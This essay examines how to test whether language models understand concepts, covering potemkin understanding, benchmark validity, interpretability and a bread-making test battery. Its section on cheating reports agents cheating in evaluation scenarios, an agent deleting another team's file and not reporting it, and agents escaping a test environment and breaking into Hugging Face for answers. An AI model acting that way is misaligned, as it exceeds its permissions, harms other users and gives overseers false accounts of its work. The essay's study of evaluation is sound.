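An examiner can ask about only a few of the situations that come up in a practice. A first-aid exam might have thirty questions, and someone who passes will see injuries the exam didn't cover. We trust the certificate anyway, because people who have one ability tend to have related ones, and their mistakes tend to follow patterns.

Someone who can explain why a burn needs cooling before a dressing can usually recognise a burn too, since she probably learned both on the same course. Some mistakes are systematic. A pupil who thinks you add fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms will get 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3, and will make the same mistake on every similar sum. A teacher who knows the common mistakes can catch each one with a question or two.

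The exceptions, such as Ryle's chess pupil, are familiar, and medical schools guard against them by making students treat patients under supervision.

We can't assume that either tendency holds for a language model. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The organizers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, which is fine for human contestants because anyone who can solve the problem could also solve it with longer numbers. Models have had trouble with longer numbers, so a high score would not predict how well they solve the same problems with less convenient numbers. Human examinations also rarely repeat a question in different words, but a small change of wording can alter a model's answer.

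### Correct definitions and wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalized this worry and tested it experimentally. They asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It explained the scheme correctly, but failed to rhyme when asked to complete a poem, and then correctly said that its words did not rhyme. The researchers call this kind of failure a potemkin, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

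In their argument, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that gives 1 to every piece of text it counts as a valid use of the concept and 0 to every other piece. There is one correct interpretation, *f\**. People hold only some of the possible interpretations, and these make up the set F_h. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which the following is true of every *f* in F_h:

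if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

Any person who answers all the keystone questions correctly understands the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them all correctly but still departs from *f\** elsewhere.

Haiku make a small example. Suppose that people either know the form or wrongly believe that the middle line has eight syllables.

| | "The lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A poem with 5, 7 and 5 | A poem with 5, 8 and 5 |
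|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistaken person | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Possible machine | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The definition alone is a keystone for people because it separates the two human rows. The machine also accepts the definition but gets both poems wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are a valid test for models if the set of interpretations open to models is the same as F_h, the set open to people. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that models make only mistakes that people also make. The argument also idealises people. A poet who knows what a haiku is may miscount the syllables once, and then his answers also fail to match *f\**, the correct interpretation. Exams for people work despite such slips, so a model's occasional slip should not count as proof that it lacks the concept.

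In the experiment, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly, by judging whether something was an example, producing an example under set constraints, or editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The table shows how often they were wrong.

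| Model | Judging examples | Producing examples | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues print the first column as twice these values, so that a model that guesses between yes and no scores 1. They did not double the other two columns, so the 40 per cent figures should not be halved. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, suspects them of doubling to get bigger numbers and mistakenly halves all three columns.

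The post's better objection is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, and they give supporting examples, but they did not measure this. An economics student who can define a dominant strategy might well struggle to invent a three-player game in which only one player has one. The experiment therefore shows that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could use a concept, but not how much better such evidence is for people.

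A second experiment, which needs no comparison with humans, had a model produce either an example of a concept or a deliberate non-example, then classify it in a separate conversation. The two answers conflicted about 32 per cent of the time for GPT-4o, but less than 2 per cent of the time for OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason before answering. Consistent answers can still be wrong, as the person with the eight-syllable haiku shows. But the large difference between the two models suggests that this inconsistency is not inherent to language models.

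Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes an earlier experiment that found a similar gap. GPT-4 and other models often failed questions about text and images that AI had generated. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, says that people, by contrast, have to understand something before they can write correctly about it.

### Newer models and coloured grids

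All these models are now old. The closest thing to a retest on newer ones is in *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), which introduces 1,600 coloured-grid puzzles about 16 concepts, such as being inside or outside something. In each puzzle, the solver sees three pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to ten new grids. There are ten because someone who has found the rule should be able to apply it every time.

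The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right. But no model got all ten grids right in as many as 24 per cent of the puzzles. That is a poor result for anyone who wants to credit the models with the rules, although it is better than it looks. If a model had the same 63 per cent chance on every grid, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only about once in a hundred puzzles:

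0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

The models evidently found a usable rule in some puzzles and missed it in others. Some failures may have been errors in applying a rule the model had found, since one wrong square made a whole grid wrong. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, which are some way behind the best, so the result doesn't show how often a leading model of late 2026 would fail this way.

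### Scores that are too high and too low

Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures what its designers claim it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two of the usual checks. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and they should correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities. If models' scores on one mathematics test tracked their spelling scores as closely as their scores on another mathematics test, we would suspect that both mathematics tests measured something more general, such as the ability to follow instructions.

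Bean and colleagues found that only 53 per cent of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of validity, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. When researchers defined what they were measuring, nearly half of their definitions were contested.

A test can also become too easy to distinguish between models. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 94.8 and 94.9 per cent on an older set of questions about materials science, but their scores differed by 18.7 percentage points on the research problems in *FrontierMat* (2026).

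The opposite error is just as important, because a sceptic can mistake a bad answer key for a lack of understanding. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert review of six physics tests on which leading models had apparently done badly. Mistakes in the tests accounted for 63 per cent of the error cases the experts audited. GPT-5.6 Sol answered more than 90 per cent of the corrected questions correctly at least once in four attempts.

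That last figure overstates the model's reliability, because a model with only a 44 per cent chance of success on each attempt would have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in four. Such a model may satisfy a physicist who can check the four answers, but not one who needs the first answer to be right. The researchers regard the average over the four attempts as the better measure of reliability.

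### Understanding as a set of abilities

Anyone designing a better test still has to say what it should measure. The philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding why something is true as a set of abilities. Someone who understands can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can also draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons are slightly different, and so correct someone who draws the wrong one.

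*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses whether people should rely on others for moral judgements or try to understand for themselves. The same contrast applies to a craft. An apprentice knows that the dough is ready if a reliable baker tells him so, but he understands why only if he can say which signs show it is ready, and can tell that the dough is not ready at the same hour the next day, when the kitchen is colder.

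Even if understanding has to be one's own in this sense, it may still come from what other people say or write. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that this can happen with moral understanding when speaker and listener cooperate, rather than one simply deferring to the other. A forum post in which an expert works through a beginner's reasons is closer to cooperation than a bare recipe is, and models have learned from both kinds of text.

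This account suits testing because examiners can observe all the abilities from outside. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, holds that we should judge knowledge by how people came by a belief, and understanding by what they achieve. If so, a model's unusual training does not rule out understanding. Stuart sets a stricter standard in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, treating understanding as a skill, and a skill as something its owner has learned and can to some degree control. Stuart denies that any current or near-future algorithm has this kind of understanding. Examiners could test part of this standard by including cases where the usual routine is wrong.

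### Understanding as internal organisation

Other philosophers think that understanding depends on how a system produces its answers, and not only on its abilities, because two systems can behave alike for very different reasons. Block, for example, imagined a machine that converses like a person by looking up its replies in a table of stored conversations.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, develops this idea from the work of the philosopher Martin Davies. In 1990 Davies used the term "tacit knowledge" more narrowly than Polanyi or Collins. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nobody could simply read the rule off it, but something inside it makes it behave as the rule describes. He set three conditions, which Budding illustrates with a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

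- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs mean something.
- Causal systematicity: inputs with the same meaning work through the same internal cause. Every sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is would lead to "Paris" by one mechanism, not by a separately memorised link for each sentence.
- Syntactic structure: those inputs share some property that sets this mechanism going.

Davies thought neural networks failed the third condition. A network represents "coffee" by a pattern of activity that differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns may share no exact property. Budding replies that the patterns need only be close to each other, as the vectors for words with similar meanings are, and that this closeness is enough for the network to process similar inputs in similar ways.

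Her evidence for the second condition is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's activity until it no longer answered a question correctly, then restored the activity piece by piece to find which parts brought the answer back. Next they changed the weights in one such part so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to other wordings and mostly did not affect unrelated facts. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the change should have affected only the sentence they targeted.

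Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over, and others spread to unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the first step may not reliably find where a fact is stored. The experiment also concerns single facts, which are very different from a skilled practice.

A closer test would look for something a baker uses in many ways, such as a sense of how far a dough has risen. A model might track this with one internal state that affects its diagnosis of problems, its timing and its advice to a beginner. If researchers altered that state and all three changed together, they would have evidence of something more like a working understanding of rising dough than a collection of sentences about it.

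### What can be read from the inside

Finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner explain that researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to read a feature from a model's activity. The probe may succeed even if the feature has no effect on what the model does. To show that the feature has an effect, researchers must change the activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

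The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned something like a map of the board while training only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's activity. When they altered that activity so that one square appeared to hold the other player's piece, the network chose moves that would have been legal on the altered board.

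Further work suggests that the network relies on many local rules to map the board. Some of these rules conflict, but their combined result is usually right. There is also no evidence that the network uses the map to try out future moves. A player could picture the board clearly and still lack the judgement to win, so even the first finding is evidence of only one part of playing Othello well.

A model's internal patterns may also be organised differently from how researchers expect. Mondorf and colleagues grouped their puzzles by concepts such as "inside and outside", and a human annotator could identify the intended concept in 97 per cent of them. The models' internal patterns were also clearly organised, but mainly by what happens to the objects, such as changing colour or moving. This gives some support to the worry behind potemkins, that models may divide up a subject differently from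 the people who write its examinations.

Interpretability can help examiners in a more modest way by showing them where to look. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) measures how strongly each test question activates an internal feature that corresponds to a concept, and averages the model's marks with those strengths as weights. Suppose three questions activate a feature for yeast with strengths 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the model gets only the first one wrong. Its ordinary mark is 67 per cent, but its mark for yeast is

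(0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0 × 1) / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.1

An examiner could then write more questions about yeast. The answers would still have to come from the model's behaviour, because no measurement of its internals can show that the bread turns out well.

Asking a model how it reached an answer is a less reliable test of understanding than it seems. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the reasoning a model writes out can be nonsensical even when its answer is right.

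### Cheating on the work itself

Even if verbal tests are doubtful, looking only at results is not necessarily safer, because an agent can get a good result in the wrong way, such as by cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent.

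Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a very large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A program that measured only the free space would have given it full marks.

These rates depend on the scenarios Gray Swan chose, and an agent would presumably cheat less if it had fewer chances. Still, a tester who looked only at Gemini 3.8 Flash's final scores could not have trusted most of them.

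Agents may also find answers that their examiners did not mean them to have. The US standards agency NIST calls this solution contamination when the information would not be available in the real situation that the test imitates. In an extreme case, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Any answers they found there would not have shown that they could solve the test's problems, although the break-in itself was evidence of skill in cybersecurity.

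Examiners need to see how an agent worked as well as what it achieved. Customers and colleagues do much of this checking of a human practitioner's work, because they notice a missing file, for example, and complain.

### Knowing when not to answer

A competent practitioner also recognises when a case is beyond her. Collins failed this test over the Einstein Telescope, when he confidently marked the physicists down for correct answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something similar in models, using difficult factual questions. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, its "hallucination rate" is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of replying that it did not know.

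Artificial Analysis put this rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In October, it reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

The rate leaves out how much each model knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model can answer 80 questions in 100 and guesses on 59 per cent of the rest, while another can answer 40 and guesses on 11 per cent of the rest. The first gives about 12 wrong answers and the second about 7. As a share of all the answers each one gives, these are

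11.8 / 91.8 ≈ 13% and 6.6 / 46.6 ≈ 14%

Someone relying on an answer would be about equally safe with either model. The second model's output would be "I don't know" far more often, which would annoy a quiz player but greatly help a nurse who can ask a doctor instead.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, but of these four models it guessed the most in Artificial Analysis's. A reliable colleague both avoids forbidden shortcuts and admits ignorance, and we might expect a person who does one to do the other. Examiners have to test models for each behaviour separately.

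### Six tests for a baker

Bread-making shows how these tests could work together. It is a physical practice with a large literature, and the results are easy to judge. Six tasks, from explaining to recovering from a mistake, would cover most of what we expect of a baker. The tasks are more informative if they all test the same knowledge, such as how temperature affects rising. A model that correctly explained that warm dough rises faster, but then told a beginner in a hot kitchen to allow extra time, would have produced a potemkin.

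Explaining is the easiest to test. An examiner might ask why bakers put steam in the oven. A good answer is that steam keeps the surface of the loaf soft for the first few minutes, so the loaf can expand before the crust sets. The examiner can then ask whether a loaf in a covered pot needs extra steam. It does not, because the lid traps moisture from the dough. Correct answers show that the model has the explanation and can connect it to a second case. But many recipe books contain both answers, so giving them does not prove that the model understands bread.

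To test diagnosis, a baker could create a fault on purpose, so that she knows the cause. She might put in three times the usual salt, which slows the yeast, and report only that the dough took hours to rise and the loaf was dense. Those symptoms also fit old yeast or a cold room, so the model would have to ask for more information. The best question is what the bread tastes like. Finding the causes of many such faults would be good evidence that a model can judge as bakers do. It would not show that the model could notice a fault itself, since the baker did that for it.

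Predictions remove the possibility that the answer is already in print. The baker uses a third less yeast than usual and warms the room by four degrees, so that one change slows the dough and the other speeds it up. Before she starts, the model gives the probability *p* that the dough will have doubled in size by noon. A common way to score this is

(p − o)²

where *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A model that says 0.8 scores 0.04 if the dough doubles and 0.64 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Saying 0.5 every time gives 0.25, so a model must do better than that over many doughs, and preferably as well as bakers who make the same predictions. This tests judgement and awareness of its limits at once, because overconfidence raises the score. A good forecaster may still have no idea what to do about a slow dough.

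A model can also be tested by having it direct novices, who do the physical work. People who have never baked could be randomly assigned to get help from a model, a recipe book or a baker on the telephone, and impartial tasters could judge their loaves. If the model's group did as well as the baker's and better than the book's, the model's advice would be useful in practice, at least to beginners like these. If the model's group did badly, the baker's group would help to show why. Even if the model's group did well, the novices would deserve some of the credit, because they had to feel the dough and decide what to tell the model.

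To bake bread itself, a model would need control of a mixer, an oven and probably a robot arm. The test would be whether it made good loaves over several weeks. Someone would have to watch the process, because an agent told to have forty loaves ready by seven could order them from another bakery. Success would establish practical competence in that kitchen, but it would be weaker evidence of understanding than it might seem. A domestic bread machine also makes decent loaves day after day by following a fixed programme, and it runs the same programme even if someone forgets the yeast.

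That is why the last test is to make something go wrong. Halfway through the morning, an assistant secretly adds far too much water to a batch. A good baker notices that the dough is slack and may bake it in tins or make flatbread instead of round loaves. If the dough cannot be saved, she throws it away and tells the shop to expect less bread. A model that did this without being told to would pass Ryle's test of training as opposed to drill, because it would have judged its own work and changed its plan. One success could be luck, so the assistant would have to cause many kinds of problems, including some that the model's developers had not thought to train it on.
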